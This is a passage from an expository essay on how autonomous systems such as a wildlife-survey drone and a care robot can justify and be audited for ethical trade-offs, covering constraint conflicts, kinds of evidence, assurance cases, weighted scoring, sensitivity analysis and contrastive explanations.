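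Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then negotiated a solution. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and removed the patient's restriction on outdoor tracking. The tool had identified the conflict, but these three people decided how to resolve it, with no patient in the session. Anyone who later has to justify tracking a patient outdoors will need the reasons from that meeting. The University of Toronto's *ASPEN (Autonomous Systems for Forest Protection)*, a published rule set for a drone that may meet people and wildlife, marks in blue what stakeholders corrected after the check, so readers can at least see such changes.

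Checking also cannot catch a conflict with a purpose that nobody wrote down. Another sample rule from Getir Yaman's group has the firefighting drone sound its alarm when it starts filming near a person. The rule in the table sends the drone home in that case, to spare the person the noise, and a third rule keeps it from flying home for five minutes after an alarm. The drone can satisfy the literal wording of all three rules by sounding the alarm, waiting five minutes and then leaving, but the person still hears the noise and the drone stays for another five minutes.

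### When every option breaks a rule

Suppose a rotor fails and the drone can land only in a nesting colony, which the reserve's licence forbids, or on a road, which aviation rules forbid. The argument that ruled out plan E now rules out both landings, so it can no longer justify the drone's choice between them.

Designers would like to rule this out in advance. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) says that if designers cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities, this is a sign that a compliant system is infeasible, which is a good reason not to deploy one. Sometimes an extra capability, such as calling a nurse, is enough. If the exercise room is too warm and the patient refuses to leave the door open, the care robot closes the door, does not start the session, and calls a nurse. The patient misses the exercise, but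 the robot respects their wish for privacy and does not exercise them in dangerous heat. Calling for help may not work for a drone that is losing height, because it may not be able to reach anyone in time.

Before accepting that there was no admissible option, an auditor should check how thoroughly the system searched for one. Even if all five survey plans had exceeded 120 metres, the drone could still have stayed on the ground. The auditor should also check earlier decisions, since a drone with nowhere legal to land may have taken off in wind that should have kept it grounded.

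If every option really does break a hard constraint, the record has to show which rule the system broke and why it broke that one rather than the other. This requires a ranking of the hard constraints, like the ranking of Asimov's laws that Dennis and Fisher verified. Someone has to set the ranking before the emergency, and it is unclear who could. The aviation authority and the conservation agency each issued a rule with no exception for the other's rule, and the drone's operator has no obvious right to decide which rule takes priority.

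### Disputes over what is hard

People also disagree about which requirements are hard. One of the care robot's rules lets it share a patient's data except when the patient has not consented or the person asking is unauthorised. The four experts could not agree on what the exception was for. One argued that it reflected a legal requirement, while two saw it as protecting the patient's autonomy. The authors sided with the expert who saw it as a legal requirement.

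The body-sensor paper has a similar tension. It lists autonomy and privacy under soft ethics, where controlled trade-offs are allowed. But it traces the goal of monitoring only what the patient has authorised to healthcare and data-protection regulations, and classes that goal as both legal and ethical. If the legal classification is right, the three people who met to decide the trade-off probably were not free to drop the restriction on outdoor tracking.

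The enforcer carries out hard and soft obligations in the same way, so a wrong label would not show in the robot's behaviour, but it would make the justification wrong. Calling a preference a hard constraint hides a trade-off that somebody ought to defend. If a legal duty is labelled soft, the system can trade it away even though the duty must be met.

A dispute over whether a constraint is binding sometimes makes no difference to the decision. A system can check this by choosing once as if the constraint were binding and once as if it were not. Suppose the reserve has a guideline of at most five minutes of identifiable footage, and residents claim that it is binding. If they are right, it rules out plans A and C, leaving B and D. In the breeding season, when the rule puts nests first, the drone flies B either way. In winter, when the rule maximises coverage, it flies B if the guideline is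 binding and A if it is not, so the operator needs an answer before take-off only then. Treating the guideline as binding until someone rules on it is the cautious choice, but it reduces coverage by 16 points on each winter flight.

### Who answers for an exception

The heat clause in the firefighting rule settles a conflict between fighting a fire and a bystander's privacy, although it looks like a fact about temperature. Its writers had already decided that fighting the fire takes priority, so the drone checks a thermometer when it starts filming instead of weighing the two.

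Many "unless" clauses are trade-offs of this kind. They are unusually easy to see in the care-robot rules because the paper marks which principles each clause supports and which it sacrifices. Suspending a session for a patient in pain supports dignity and avoiding harm but sacrifices the benefit of exercise. Default responses can contain trade-offs too. Refusing food between meals protects the patient's health at the expense of dignity and autonomy. The marks are only pluses and minuses, so they do not show how much of one principle is worth giving up for another.

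Some exceptions come from a user's choice rather than a trade-off that designers made. In an appendix, Troquard and colleagues describe a post office that calls people by number unless someone has opted in to giving up their turn. Ana, who holds number 3, has agreed to let blind customers go first, so the system thanks her and calls Luc, who is blind and holds number 5. Bob, at number 4, keeps his turn. Ana chose to give up her place, unlike the bystander near the fire, who made no such choice.

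The firefighting drone's operator has to show that the camera started, what the sensors reported and which version of the rule the drone ran. The people who wrote the rule have to defend letting fire outweigh privacy and using 35 degrees as the sign of a fire. If the drone films someone on a hot day when there is no fire, it has followed its rule correctly, so the people who wrote the rule should answer the complaint.

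## What counts as ethical evidence and how it supports a claim

The height limit rules out none of the four remaining plans, so the operator's case for B depends on evidence. That evidence includes the predicted nest disturbances and minutes of identifiable footage. These predictions don't show whether the residents mind being filmed, what good practice in bird surveys is, or what the operator decided last spring, all of which also matter to the choice.

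### Five kinds of evidence

Predicted effects support claims about what a plan would do. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) calls for empirical evidence of how likely each benefit and harm is, first from testing and then from monitoring during use. Predictions fail when conditions differ from those in which the data were collected, as when engineers apply a disturbance model for gulls to terns. They can also measure the wrong thing. Minutes of footage measure how much the camera recorded, not how much harm the recording did. Porter and colleagues list how to measure privacy invasion and psychological harm among their open questions. Benefits need the same scrutiny, since plan A's extra coverage has value only if somebody uses the data.

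A survey of residents gives stated preferences, which support claims about what the respondents want. It can also reveal thresholds, such as how much filming a resident will accept for bird research. But answers depend on how the question is worded, and people may misjudge how they will feel about a drone they have never heard.

A system that runs for months can also infer preferences from behaviour. If residents go indoors whenever the drone appears, they probably dislike it. The inference is weaker when people do nothing, because residents who don't complain may not know where to complain or may have given up. Collecting this evidence can also do harm, since the drone might have to watch people more closely to learn whether they mind being watched. Autili and colleagues leave open how a system can learn from feedback without violating privacy.

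Recognised norms include professional codes, local customs and published principles that do not have the force of law. Their support for a claim does not depend on who answered a survey. Porter and colleagues note that public and private bodies published well over 80 major sets of AI principles between 2014 and 2019, and that the values in them largely match four principles of medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respecting autonomy. They treat this agreement as a starting point, which seems right. The agreement is good evidence that harm to wildlife matters, but it cannot establish whether better data justifies disturbing five more nests.

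Past decisions support claims about consistency. If the operator flew plan B over this colony last May, the residents and the conservation agency could reasonably expect B again. That expectation depends on the two situations being alike in the respects that mattered, and the old decision may still have been wrong. An auditor should not count forty flights that followed the same untested rule as forty precedents, because they repeat one decision and add little to the case for the rule.

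### From "people prefer this" to "there is reason to do this"

Suppose most residents say they prefer plan B. Concluding from this that the operator has a reason to fly it requires another premise, that these people's wishes count on this question. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such a premise a warrant. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises Toulmin's model of argument, in which data support a claim, a warrant links the two, backing supports the warrant, a qualifier states how strongly the claim holds, and rebuttals name the exceptions.

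Here the survey answers are the data, and the warrant is that people should have a say in whether others film them. This warrant is reasonable for footage of homes but does not apply to nests, because disturbing terns could still harm them even if the residents did not care.

Manipulation can undermine evidence about preferences through either the data or the warrant. If a company that wants the footage submits a hundred fake approvals, the data are false and an auditor can discard them. The problem is harder when the approvals are real but engineered, for instance through a consent form with "yes" already ticked. The residents did agree, but the warrant holds only if they made up their own minds. Porter and colleagues require that a system not unduly nudge or coerce people, but they leave open what counts as undue. An adaptive system can also create the preference that it later measures.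 After a year of daily flights, residents may stop objecting out of fatigue, and the software would record this as growing acceptance.

Preferences can also be uninformed. Residents who agree to a "wildlife survey" without knowing that the camera can identify faces have not agreed to being identified. Porter and colleagues count consent only if people have the relevant information and the chance to opt out. Being informed matters less for a refusal, because a resident can have a reason to object to the camera over her garden without understanding its resolution. If she refuses because of a false rumour, the operator can correct the rumour and ask again.

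The survey misses some preferences because some householders don't reply, walkers were not in the village when it ran, and birds can't answer. Where asking people is not feasible, Porter and colleagues think it acceptable for trustworthy regulators to consent on their behalf. This is more appropriate for passing walkers than for householders whom the operator could have visited. Treating silence as agreement would be worse, since the operator could gain support by asking fewer people. For the birds, the evidence has to come from predicted effects and conservation norms instead of preferences.

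Porter and colleagues define the use of a system as ethically acceptable if the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Under this definition, people's actual preferences do not determine whether a system is acceptable, because one resident may object for a poor reason and a whole village may put up with something it would be entitled to refuse. A survey is still useful for applying the standard, because residents may raise reasonable objections that the engineers had not thought of.

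### Three ways to represent uncertainty

Autili and colleagues ask which representation of uncertainty suits ethical reasoning. They name probability, fuzzy degrees and evidence theory as candidates but do not choose among them. Each handles a different problem, so one system may need all three.

Probabilities suit the nest figures because people can check them against later counts. If a model gives a 30% chance that a flight will disturb more than five nests, about 30% of such flights should do so. If the ranges for two plans overlap, this uncertainty can reverse the choice between them.

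A fuzzy degree measures how well a vague description fits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if observers have counted exactly four disturbed nests, it may be unclear whether four is "low disturbance". Designers might decide that one nest fits the description fully (1.0), four fit it partly (0.4) and nine do not fit it at all (0). The 0.4 is not a probability, and more counting would not change it. *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems* (Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues) mentions two approaches, RELAX and FLAGS, that make requirements fuzzy so that a system can prioritise among them. For an ethical requirement, choosing the scale is itself a value judgement, and averaging the scales of people who disagree might satisfy none of them.

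Evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, is useful when information is missing. It can assign support to a set of possibilities without dividing that support among them. Suppose the hamlet has ten households. Five say that they accept filming, two say that they reject it, and three do not reply. For a household picked at random, the support is:

| Possibility | Support |
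|---|---|
| Accepts filming | 0.5 |
| Rejects filming | 0.2 |
| Either one (uncommitted) | 0.3 |

The theory derives two numbers from this. Belief in a claim adds up the support for every set of possibilities that guarantees the claim. Plausibility adds up the support for every set that is compatible with it. If m(X) is the support for a set X, then:

- Bel(A) = the sum of m(X) over every X contained in A
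- Pl(A) = the sum of m(X) over every X that overlaps A

The belief that the household accepts filming is therefore 0.5, and the plausibility is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The true share of households that accept lies between the two, depending on the views of the three that did not reply. For rejection, the range is 0.2 to 0.5.

To give a single probability, someone would have had to guess what the silent households think. Splitting them evenly between acceptance and refusal gives 0.65, and assuming that they resemble the households that answered gives 5/7, or about 0.71. A larger village in which everyone replied and 65% accepted would also give 0.65, so that figure doesn't show that three households never answered, or that the obvious next step is to ask them. If the operator's policy is to film only where at least 60% of households accept, both figures pass, but the belief of 0.5 shows that the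 true share may be too low.

This objection applies to using a single number, which probability theory does not require. A statistician could instead keep a distribution of possible acceptance rates, and its width would show the same gap.

Evidence theory also has trouble when sources disagree. Its standard method for combining independent sources, Dempster's rule, multiplies their supports, discards the part where they contradict each other and scales up the rest. Suppose a log of complaints gives 0.4 support to rejection and leaves 0.6 uncommitted. Combining it with the survey discards 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and leaves a belief in acceptance of 0.375 and a plausibility of 0.6. The sources here are probably not independent, because the same residents answer surveys and file complaints. The operator also ought to keep any contradiction between what people told the surveyor and what they later complained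 about, because it is ethical evidence, even if discarding a contradiction between two sensors may be sensible.

### Assumptions the system can check while running

Designers often have to rely on assumptions they cannot test before deployment. Bencomo and colleagues call these assumptions "claims" and write them into a goal model, a diagram that links a system's goals to the different ways of achieving them and shows which qualities each way helps or hurts.

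Their simplest example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Cleaning at night keeps energy costs down, but an occupant who gets up might trip over the robot. Cleaning when the apartment is empty removes that danger but costs more. Each option helps one quality and hurts the other, so the model gives no reason to prefer either. The designers settle the choice by adding the claim "no tripping hazard", which cancels the safety objection to cleaning at night.

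The robot cannot observe a tripping hazard directly, so its designers break the claim into assumptions it can monitor. One is that the light level stays constant, since an occupant who wakes up would probably turn on a lamp. Another is that the robot detects no shock. If either assumption is false, the top claim is false too, and the robot switches to cleaning when the apartment is empty. When the owners later ask why the robot costs so much to run, it could explain that it has to avoid tripping people and that the owners keep turning the lights on at night.

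The light sensor is better for this purpose because it can give a warning before anyone is hurt. The other sensor may show that the claim is false only after an occupant has fallen over the robot in the dark. A claim about people's safety needs at least one monitored sign that comes before the harm.

In the same example, the owners understand the explanation but still find the costs unacceptable. The developers then change the robot to try again the night after an interruption before giving up on night cleaning. Monitoring had worked as intended and had shown that people did move around at night, but the owners now wanted a different balance between money and risk, which no sensor could have detected.

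Bencomo and colleagues tested the mechanism on GridStix, a network of battery-powered river sensors for predicting floods. Its designers had chosen WiFi over Bluetooth for floods, although WiFi uses more power, because laboratory tests suggested that Bluetooth would leave more sensors cut off. They tested the claim "Bluetooth too risky" in a simulator built from several months of data from the river Ribble installation, which was no longer running. When monitoring contradicted the claim, the simulated network switched to Bluetooth. At 30% cloud cover, which limits solar charging, the network lasted about 250 hours instead of about 180. Above roughly 40% cloud cover, the ability to switch brought no benefit. In both examples, the system could only choose among strategies its designers had defined beforehand.

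A drone could use claims in a similar way. Its rule of putting nests first might depend on the claim "birds are nesting here". If its camera showed empty nests in July, that claim would be false and the drone would go back to maximising coverage. Its limit on filming might depend on the claim "the survey of residents is still current", which would become false after a year or when a new family moved in.

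### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a whole system to the evidence for it. Industries such as rail, aviation and nuclear power use assurance cases mainly to argue that a system is safe, and call these "safety cases".

Hawkins works through a case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The supporting argument is that its makers have reduced the risk from every identified hazard as far as reasonably practicable. This produces separate sub-claims for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Engineers keep dividing each sub-claim until a test result or other evidence can support it directly.

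Later information can defeat such an argument, so it is not a proof. Hawkins distinguishes rebutting a claim, by giving evidence that it is false, from undercutting it, by breaking its link to the evidence. Suppose the claim is that plan B disturbs fewer nests than plan C. Counts from ten flights in which B disturbed more nests would rebut it. Learning that biologists had built the prediction model for another species would undercut it. B might still disturb fewer nests, but the prediction would no longer be a reason to believe that.

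When a system adapts, a case written before deployment may soon describe a configuration that the system no longer uses. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, address this with a method called ENTRUST, which produces a new version of the case after each reconfiguration. They applied it to two proof-of-concept systems, a currency-trading service and an underwater vehicle that measures conditions in the ocean. The vehicle has four requirements:

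1. Take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres travelled.
2. Use no more than 120 joules on its sensors over the same distance.
3. Among the configurations that do both, choose one that minimises cost = w₁E + w₂/s, where E is the energy used, s is the speed, and w₁ and w₂ are weights.
4. Stop if it finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in its sensors.

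Before deployment, engineers verify what does not depend on conditions at sea, such as the ability to stop. They put this evidence into an argument and leave gaps for results obtained during operation. When a sensor slows down or fails, the controller updates its model of the vehicle, checks possible configurations and selects one. It fills the gaps with the results of those checks and stores the new version of the argument, so an auditor can later find the version for any past configuration.

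The evidence in an ENTRUST case comes from the same analysis that selected the configuration. This helps keep the justification faithful, but an error in the model would affect both the choice and the case for it. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the requirements are correct, so the case can show that a configuration has the lowest cost but not that the weights are right. In an ethical trade-off, people would mostly dispute the requirements themselves, including the weights.

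PRAISE, the ethics assurance pattern of Porter and colleagues, is meant for those disputes. It is a template for arguing that the use of a system is ethically acceptable. A team lists the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy for each affected group, and then compares the groups. No group may bear only risks, and a group that bears risks for minimal benefit must receive something more. In their example of an imaginary robo-taxi service, these rules protect human taxi drivers who may lose their work. Applied to the drone, the pattern would raise the question of what the residents gain from a bird survey that films them, which the scores of the five plans leave out. If they gain nothing, the arrangement is still unfair even if their loss is reduced by cutting the footage from ten minutes to two.

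PRAISE could not simply fill the gaps in an ENTRUST argument. Porter and colleagues insist that PRAISE is a framework for human deliberation that nobody should automate, whereas a drone may have seconds to choose a plan. People could use PRAISE before the season to examine the rule that puts nests first, and an ENTRUST-style case could then show that each flight followed the rule. This combination is only a suggestion. Porter and colleagues left real applications to later work, and in 2026 Autili and colleagues still listed the runtime evidence and assurance cases needed to audit ethical adaptation as an open research question.

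### Confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case usually know which conclusion they want, so they may look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. Hawkins calls Nancy Leveson probably the most prominent critic of safety cases and lists confirmation bias among her objections. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say that Leveson (2011) suggests in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that safety cases may do harm even if their cost is ignored. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that writing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

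The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 gives some support to both sides. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. But he concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

Defenders of safety cases accept that the risk is real. Habli and colleagues call this criticism credible, but reject others as based on false premises. Hawkins would make the writers argue against their own case by looking for significant challenges each time they add a level to it. They can then rebut a challenge, change the system or the argument, give grounds for confidence, set conditions on how people operate the system, or monitor for counter-evidence during use. In the pump example, the writers check their list of hazards and find that it omits allergic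 reactions to the materials, which experience with earlier pumps had revealed. They add the hazard to the list and a sub-claim to the argument. Hawkins also wants them to keep a record of challenges they have answered, so that readers can see what the writers considered.

Recording counter-evidence should limit the bias but won't remove it. The people who list the challenges want the case to succeed, so they may pick challenges they can answer. An independent review, which Hawkins also requires, gives some protection against this. The pump example shows how the method works but does not measure how much bias it removes.

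Software can generate a one-sided case if its template has room only for supporting evidence. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, in *Architecting Trustworthy Self-adaptive Systems*, describe each new version of an ENTRUST case as one that "confirms the correctness" of the reconfigured system. The drone's template could also have places for known doubts about the prediction model and for the number of nests that the flight actually disturbed. If the model predicted one disturbance for plan B and observers counted five, the operator would have to address that result in every later case that relied on the same model.

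## Why this option and not another: comparison by weights

The evidence supports predictions of what each plan would do, and the height limit has already removed plan E, but neither ranks plan B above A or C. So far the drone has chosen among them with a rule that puts nests first in the breeding season. Self-adaptive systems more often use a weighted sum, which multiplies each value's score by a weight and adds the results. A large gain in coverage can then make up for a small loss elsewhere, which the nests-first rule never allows.

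### What can be settled without weights

Plan D drops out before anyone sets a price, because it does worse than plan B on all three measures.

An option is Pareto-optimal when no other admissible option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. D fails this test when compared with B, while A, B and C pass. A has the best coverage, B has the fewest disturbances and the least footage, and C lies between them on all three measures. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) describes the scores of such options as a front along which improving one objective necessarily worsens another.

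The test does not help choose among A, B and C. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the example of policy during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to limit deaths, economic damage and psychological harm at once. Many policies were Pareto-optimal, and different countries chose different ones. The test also rules out fewer options as the number of objectives grows, until nearly every option is Pareto-optimal. If the reserve also measured noise, D might pass just by being the quietest plan.

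*Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) draws the same conclusion for engineering design, that the Pareto test orders the alternatives but choosing one takes information about preferences. *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* (2026) argues that the option that best fits people's preferences may not even be Pareto-optimal, in which case the test would reject it. That can't happen to the drone as long as less missed area, fewer disturbed nests and less footage are always better, because then everyone has a reason to prefer B to D. It can happen if the measures leave something out, for example if D's route avoids a churchyard during a funeral. Before an auditor accepts that D was worse, she should check whether the three measures cover what people care about.

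### Adding up the prices

A weight states how much one unit of a value counts against one unit of another. A plan's total is then:

total = (weight on area × % missed) + (weight on nests × disturbances) + (weight on footage × minutes)

Suppose the operator has set the weights at 1 for each percentage point of missed area, 3 for each expected nest disturbance and 1 for each minute of identifiable footage. One expected disturbance then counts as much as three percentage points of missed area or three minutes of footage. Lower weighted totals are better.

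| Plan | Missed area × 1 | Disturbances × 3 | Footage × 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 18 | 10 | 32 |
| B | 20 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| C | 13 | 12 | 6 | 31 |

The drone flies plan B. (D would score 31, and it would lose to B under any positive weights.)

The differences on each criterion justify the choice better than the totals, because "25 against 32" doesn't show what the drone gave up. Compared with B, plan A scores 16 points better on missed area but 15 worse on nests and 8 worse on footage, so its total is 7 points worse.

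The comparison also shows which reasons the choice depended on. The nests contributed most to the case for B, but their 15 points are less than the 16 for coverage, which favoured A. If footage had carried no weight, A would have won with the lower total, 22 against 23. An operator who told residents that the drone flew B to protect nesting birds would be giving the larger reason but omitting footage, which the choice also depended on.

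### How easily the choice reverses

People choose the weights and estimate the disturbances, and they could reasonably have arrived at different numbers. A sensitivity analysis calculates how much a weight or estimate must change before a different plan ranks first.

If w is the weight on missed area, plan A's total is 4w + 28 and plan B's is 20w + 5. The two are equal when w = 23/16, or about 1.44, and A has the lower total above that. No positive weights select plan C, since weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal options, as *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) points out.

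Changing the forecast can also change which plan scores better, even with the original weights. If A's expected disturbances are d, its total is 14 + 3d, which is lower than B's 25 when d is below about 3.7. The range given for A is 3 to 9, so the drone may have flown the wrong plan by its own weights.

A justification should report both reversals because they call for different remedies. A farmer who thinks coverage should get 50% more weight has a different view of what matters, and a survey of the birds will not settle that disagreement. Whether A would disturb three nests or six is a factual question that a biologist might be able to answer before the next flight.

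Reporting each reversal separately can make the choice look safer than it is, since both numbers may be wrong at once. If A's expected disturbances were 5, which alone would not change the result, the system would choose A at any area weight above 1.25.

The drone would choose A only if the weight on footage fell below one eighth. Residents and the operator could therefore disagree about whether a minute of footage should count half as much or twice as much, and the drone would still fly B.

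The nests-first rule is sturdier here, but only because it ignores coverage. It would still pick B if B missed 90% of the area.

The full comparison in a justification might read: "Plan B had the lowest weighted total, 25 against 32 for plan A. Plan A would have surveyed 16 percentage points more of the area, but with five more expected nest disturbances and eight more minutes of identifiable footage. Plan A would have been chosen if the weight on missed area had been above 1.44, or if its expected disturbances had been below 3.7, which the estimate does not rule out."

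### Equal weights on unequal scales

The drone's weights apply to percentages, nests and minutes, so each weight has a plain meaning. Many planners first convert every measure to a scale from 0 to 1, and the conversion can determine the result.

Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, describe a robot with two routes to its goal:

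| Route | Travel time | Collision cost | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a private and a semi-private area | 3.414 | 1 | 3 |
| Around them | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A route's score on each attribute is 1 minus its cost divided by the highest cost among the routes, so higher is better. With equal weights, the route around the private areas wins 0.333 to 0.215, although it is slower and more likely to end in a collision. The example is meant to show how hard it is to see why a planner made its choice.

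The result comes from the scaling, which shrinks the difference in travel time to 0.147 against 0, while the difference in intrusiveness takes up the whole scale. A designer could just as reasonably have given the better route 1 and the worse route 0 on each attribute. The first route would then win by 0.667 to 0.333 with the same equal weights. An auditor therefore needs to know the scaling as well as the weights to reproduce the decision, and she learns very little from the statement "we treated all three values equally".

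The people who set such weights find them hard to reason about. For *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning*, Nilsson (2023) interviewed stakeholders and grouped their difficulties under mathematics, complexity and lack of time. One trap Nilsson mentions is that even when a cost function favours safety, the safest path may still not have the lowest cost, because another is much faster and only slightly less safe.

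Some methods use the shape of the Pareto front to choose an option without explicit weights. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) informally defines a "knee" as a Pareto-optimal option from which a small improvement on any objective would cause a large deterioration on at least one other. To pick the knee, someone still has to decide whether two more disturbed nests are a large deterioration compared with ten points of coverage, which is the same judgement that a weight expresses.

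### Explaining a plan by its rivals

A drone with five plans can list them all. A robot that chooses an action at every junction of a building has far too many possible routes to list, so its explanation can include only a few alternatives. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed a way to find them.

MDP stands for Markov decision process, a model of a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Their example is a robot that drives through a building and should arrive soon, avoid obstacles and stay out of people's way. The method has five steps:

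1. The designers model each quality attribute (a property that the planner tries to improve, such as travel time) so that the software can calculate it for any plan and name it in ordinary words.
2. The planner finds the plan with the lowest weighted sum.
3. For one attribute, the software demands an improvement on that plan, for instance a route at least five minutes shorter.
4. The planner solves the problem again under that demand. If it finds a plan, that plan is the rival.
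5. The software fills in a template that gives the improvement the robot could have had, what would have got worse, and the verdict that the gain "is not worth" the loss.

The software repeats steps 3 to 5 for every attribute. If nothing can improve an attribute, the explanation states that it already has its best possible value.

The fourth step is a constrained optimisation. The planner looks for the plan that costs least on the other attributes, among all the plans that achieve the required improvement:

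minimise Σ x(s,a) · C′(s,a), subject to Σ x(s,a) · Q(s,a) ≤ θ

Here x(s,a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, and Q(s,a) is how much that action adds to the attribute being limited. The limit θ is the current plan's value minus the improvement demanded. C′ is the original weighted cost with the weight on this attribute reduced to nearly zero, because the limit already constrains it. Further constraints ensure a usable plan by requiring the robot to begin at the start, end at the goal, leave every state in between as often as it enters it, and always take the same action in the same state. Without that last condition, the standard technique could return a plan that chooses randomly between actions in some states, which would be harder to describe to a user.

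In the drone example, no admissible plan disturbs fewer nests or records less footage than B, so only coverage could improve. Suppose the software requires at least five more percentage points of coverage, which limits the missed area to 15%. Plans A and C both qualify. Without the area weight, C has a penalty of 18 and A has a penalty of 28, so the planner returns C. The explanation would then be that C covers 7 more percentage points of the area than B, but that this is not worth disturbing three more nests and recording four more minutes of footage.

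All of that is correct, but it leaves out plan A. A is the only plan that could overtake B under different weights, so it is the rival an auditor most needs to see. The software would have returned A if it had required ten more points of improvement, so the size of the required improvement determines which rival people see.

Sukkerd and colleagues also noticed that a small demand can produce an alternative so similar to the chosen plan that the user learns nothing from comparing them, while a large one may be impossible to meet. They suggest a soft constraint, under which the planner is penalized for missing the target but must still improve on the original plan. They leave open how to set the target and the penalty, but suggest that the target could come from a user's question. For systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous physical change, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*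 (2026) turns the user's question into a constraint, solves the planning problem again and compares the two plans. A farmer who asked "why not plan A?" would then get an answer about plan A.

Values without a natural unit are harder to report. Collisions can be counted and travel time measured, but intrusiveness has no standard measure, so the designers assign penalties to public, semi-private and private areas. A total penalty of 7, for example, would mean nothing to a user, so the explanation gives the number of places at each level of intrusiveness, such as five where the robot will not intrude and two where it will intrude somewhat. This is much easier to understand, but the planner still adds up the penalties, which the user never sees. If the designers set the penalty for a private office only slightly higher than the one for a corridor, the user could not tell from the number of places.

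### Whether such explanations help

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 106 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded seven who gave invalid answers, which left 297 answers, three from each of the 99 remaining participants.

Each participant received a price list in dollars, such as $1 for every second of travel time, and had to treat it as their own preference. They then saw a map with the robot's route and judged whether the route was the best available at those prices. It was the best in half of the scenarios, and in the other half the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the route's expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 of the 99 participants also saw the contrastive explanations, with one to three alternative routes.

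The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with explanations (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this does not mean that people were right 3.8 times as often, although the paper's discussion describes it as "3.8 times more likely to be correct". The published regression coefficients allow a rough conversion for an average participant and question:

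| Robot's priorities | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Match the participant's | about 68% | about 89% |
| Differ from the participant's | about 44% | about 75% |

This is still a large effect. The bottom row matters most for an audit because it covers the cases where people should object. Without explanations, participants were slightly worse than chance at noticing that the robot had the wrong priorities, yet they were about as confident as in the other scenarios. Showing people a plan and its scores is evidently not enough for them to oversee it.

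The experiment does not show which part of the explanations helped. Participants who received explanations saw alternative routes with their gains and losses, while the others had to find alternatives on the map themselves. A list of the same alternatives, without any statement about which gains were worth which losses, might have worked just as well.

The study also did not test ethical disagreement. Participants were told how much weight to give to intruding on someone's office, so they did not have to choose that weight or agree on it with anyone else. The result supports the claim that contrasts help people detect a mismatch between a plan and a given set of priorities, which is part of an auditor's job. It provides no evidence that contrasts help people judge whether the priorities are right.

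*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) found more mixed results. In the study, 100 people saw seven kinds of explanation for a robot's route on a grid and rated how well they understood each one and whether they trusted it to be correct. Adding a reason to a move ("because it leads to the shortest route") raised both ratings. Explaining only the critical moves, where the choice between actions makes a large difference, saved time but lowered both ratings. Trust fell even though the shorter explanation stated that all other decisions led to equivalent routes.

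These were people's own ratings, whereas Sukkerd and colleagues checked answers against a known solution. The difference matters because a justification can gain trust by being longer without being better. An operator who picked the format residents trusted most might bury the one trade-off that mattered under a list of turns.

Work on helping people set the weights is at an earlier stage. *What Impact Do My Preferences Have?* (Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson) presents OBJUST, a tool that uses pictures and contrastive text to show people how their stated preferences change a robot's plan. Results from seven participants suggest that the tool helps, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

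### Summaries of many plans

A contrast explains one decision, but someone who has to approve the weights for a whole season needs to know what the system would do under many different settings. Wohlrab and colleagues address this by running the planner at least 200 times, with weights spread evenly over the possible range, and then summarising the resulting plans.

The summary uses three techniques. Dimensionality reduction replaces dozens of variables with two or three combined ones that capture most of the differences between the plans. Clustering then groups similar plans into what the researchers call strategies. Finally, a decision tree finds the weights at which the system switches from one action to another.

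One of their test cases was DARTSim, a simulated fleet of drones that looks for targets while trying not to be shot down. Flying low finds more targets but is more dangerous. The planner had two weights that add up to 1, one on avoiding destruction and one on not missing targets. The clustering produced three strategies: "risk-taker" plans, which accounted for 81.5% of the runs, and two more cautious groups with about 9% each. At one point in the mission, the decision tree found this pattern:

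| Weight on avoiding destruction | What the fleet does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.82 | Descends by two levels |
| 0.82 to 0.91 | Keeps its height |
| 0.91 or more | Climbs by one level |

At this point in the mission, the fleet would descend whether safety weighed 0.5 or 0.7, so officers discussing priorities would not need to argue over those two values for this decision. Even someone who sets safety at 0.8 to be very cautious gets the riskiest of the three actions.

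The summaries leave a good deal out:

- The combined variables that Wohlrab and colleagues plot for their two systems miss between 22% and 44% of the variation among the plans.
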